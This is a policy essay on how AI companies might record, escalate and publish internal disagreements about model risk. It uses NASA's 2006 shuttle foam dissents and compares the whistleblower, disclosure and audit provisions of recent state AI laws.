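Discovery lifted off on July 4 and reached the station without damage from foam. Satellite Today's *Shuttle Discovery Launch Doesn’t Resolve All Problems* (2006) reports that Griffin declined to take the credit when asked whether he felt vindicated. He was right to decline, because one success could not show who had judged the risk correctly. Even at the engineers' odds, more than 99 flights in 100 would avoid a catastrophe.

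The signed objections were more useful at the next review, in August, when NASA had to decide whether to launch Atlantis with the same kind of ramps. Managers could compare the reasons they had given in June with what had happened in July. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran the review, said the tank had performed as expected but warned against calling it an improvement because two of the foam losses had been fairly large, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA STS-115 Post-Flight Readiness Review Press Conference* (2006).

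This time Scolese signed without comment. O'Connor voted to launch but attached a written exception giving his reasons. Harwood's *Readiness review clears Atlantis pending final issues* (2006) summarises them: Griffin had accepted the known risk for the agency, the need to build the station had not changed, and the risk was "no worse" than in July. An outsider could tell from the exception that O'Connor had changed his vote without deciding that the ramps were safe.

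Engineers also used the written procedure. NASASpaceflight's *NASA prepare for interesting FRR* (2006) reports that in documents dated August 11, they dissented from a proposal to lower the rating from "probable" to "infrequent". They argued that tests had confirmed how the foam failed and that some foam came off on every flight. The rating was still "probable/catastrophic" when the August review ended.

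But the record also made it easier to fly again, because O'Connor could cite Griffin's earlier acceptance. An executive's acceptance of a risk for a few flights can become permanent if each later review relies on the one before. A NASA team was redesigning the ramps, and the first new ones were due the following year. An AI company that accepts a disputed risk should likewise set a date or a model version at which the acceptance expires.

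NASA's formal procedure for such disputes also requires a joint memo, which is worth copying. According to the *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. The manager's decision becomes part of the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator. According to the FAQ, other programmes had found that writing the memo often clarified the dispute enough to settle it. Writing one would take the biosecurity specialist and the head of the biology team perhaps a day.

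The comparison with AI has an important limit. O'Connor and Scolese could accept Griffin's decision because the crew could take refuge on the space station and the astronauts had publicly supported the launch. People whom a dangerous model might harm have no such refuge, and nobody has asked them whether they support the release. The nearest equivalent to the refuge is a release that the company can restrict or withdraw before much harm occurs.

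### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a company to send a good-faith disagreement about risk to a wider body, though several come close to doing so.

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, already in force, bars developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees can use on a good-faith belief. The company must update the employee who reported every month and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in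 the AI Sector* (2025).

The biosecurity specialist could therefore use the channel without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who thinks the biology team gave the model too few attempts may not be ready to allege a danger on that scale. Even if the specialist does, the law entitles them to hear about the company's response, but not to get a new answer to the question. The channel would have been no use to the testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o.

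In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to assigning clear responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation and to giving those responsible the resources they need. They also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the code lists open challenge to risk decisions as one sign of it. Of these texts, the code comes closest to protecting ordinary disagreement, but it leaves the procedure to the company.

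The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, concentrates on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments before deploying a model and how its internal governance ensures that it follows its own process. The act contains no employee channel, protection from retaliation or route for dissent. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A company could presumably make that argument about a panel it had appointed.

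Illinois combines the two approaches and adds an audit. Its whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and include an anonymous channel with monthly updates, as in California. From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor examines the company's internal controls and governance, and whether it has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

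An auditor of this kind could find that a company ignored its own procedure for disputes, if the company has one, but would not normally decide whether a model was above a biological threshold.

These laws could still make a voluntary procedure much stronger. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to follow its own framework, and California has a similar rule. A company that wrote a right of referral into its framework would therefore have a legal duty to honour it. Company lawyers may respond by advising that the procedure be left out of the framework or described vaguely. Regulators could counter this by requiring every framework to explain how staff can challenge a safety judgment, while leaving the details of the procedure to each company.

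### Auditors, overseeing boards and embedded assessors

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that frontier developers adopt internal audit, an older corporate practice. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of its executives, and they check whether its risk management works. Schuett suggested they could also hear concerns from whistleblowers. Internal auditors would be well placed to tell a board that executives had rejected six referrals in a row, though they would need outside help to judge the biology.

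Companies were slow to take up the idea, at least in their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rated twelve companies' documents in December 2025, gave seven zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic did best, at 75 percent. The assessment also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company may do more than it publishes, but if its policy does not identify who decides, outsiders will struggle to hold anyone responsible.

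The same assessment found that a company matching the best practice of its peers on every risk governance criterion would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. This was the widest such gap among the four areas assessed, and it suggests that many companies could improve their governance by adopting practices their peers already use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to oversee models that companies use internally more directly. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce company policy through technical monitoring and human review. They would cover the period when a mistake can already do harm but no customer or journalist has seen the model. They would also be a natural place to send a dispute before anyone had set a launch date. To keep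 responsibility clear, the company would have to specify whether the board could stop a deployment or only object to one.

The outside evaluators who began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 can make it harder for executives to avoid responsibility. If an evaluator has reported a weakness in writing, an executive cannot later claim that nobody knew about it. But a company may treat the evaluators' presence as approval. Apollo's four claims about secret subversion, for example, do not cover biological weapons, so a company that advertises "independent assessment" of its models should state which questions the evaluators answered.

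### The objection that companies should not decide

All of these arrangements leave the final decision with the company. Jackson (2026) objects to that in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, written for the newsletter Transformer the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson gave OpenAI credit but called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to decide whether a new model is safe enough for the public. Companies make money by having the best model, and even if one behaves well, its competitors may rush to take advantage. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

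A government veto would leave a company free to withhold anything it liked. One reader therefore missed the point in replying that OpenAI made the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it.

A better, practical reply is that a government would need experts, access to the models and the ability to answer within weeks. Recent departures from the NRC show how quickly an agency can lose expertise. Public ownership also doesn't remove the pressure to go ahead. Griffin was a public official, and he still had a deadline and a space station to finish. Jackson could fairly answer that NASA was judging its own shuttle, and that a separate regulator would have had less reason to hurry.

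Jackson's argument is strongest for disputes about acceptable risk. A good panel can correct a company's reading of its biology tests, but neither a panel nor a chief executive can consent to a danger on the public's behalf. Yet government approval would not make referrals unnecessary. The FDA had full authority over eteplirsen and still had to settle a disagreement among its own officials about one number. For now, the three state laws require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, but not permission before a release, so a company that waits for a regulator to settle its disputes will be settling them alone in the meantime.

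### What to record and publish

NASA released the signed certificate within days, so reporters could ask O'Connor and Scolese why they had objected and yet accepted the launch. An AI company could publish a similar page with each release that involved a referral. For the hypothetical biological dispute, it might look like this:

| Entry | What the company records | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
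| Question | Exact wording, with the model version and standard of review | All of it |
| Vote | Below the threshold, 3–2 | The numbers and the panel's membership |
| Dissent | The two dissenters' reasons, in their own words | The text, without dangerous technical detail |
| Decision | The executive's name, the release conditions and the reasons | All of it |
| Overruling, if company policy allows it | Which finding the executive rejected, and why | All of it, except dangerous technical detail |
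| Expiry | The date or event that reopens the question | All of it |

The dissenters should write their own section, since the winning side tends to make an objection sound weaker when summarizing it. Whoever overrules them should give reasons that address that section point by point. "We considered all views" would not be enough. Griffin, by contrast, listed the conditions for a disaster, which gave engineers something specific to dispute.

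Publication can discourage people from speaking frankly. A junior employee may not want a future employer to read that they tried to stop a launch, so the company should let staff withhold their names from the public version. Executives should not have that option, because publication is meant to identify who accepted the risk. Publishing how each panel member voted would make members more accountable but also easier to lobby before the next case, so a company might reasonably publish only the vote totals.

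Some details of a biological dispute could help an attacker. The RAISE Act requires a developer that redacts a document it has to publish to describe and justify the redaction as far as safety allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The same rule would work for referrals, but the dissenters should also see the redacted version first and be able to say publicly whether it misrepresents their objection.

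The company should also publish referrals that stopped a release. New York requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. If companies publish only what the law requires, the public will learn only of the dissents that failed, and staff deciding whether to object will get the impression that objecting never works.
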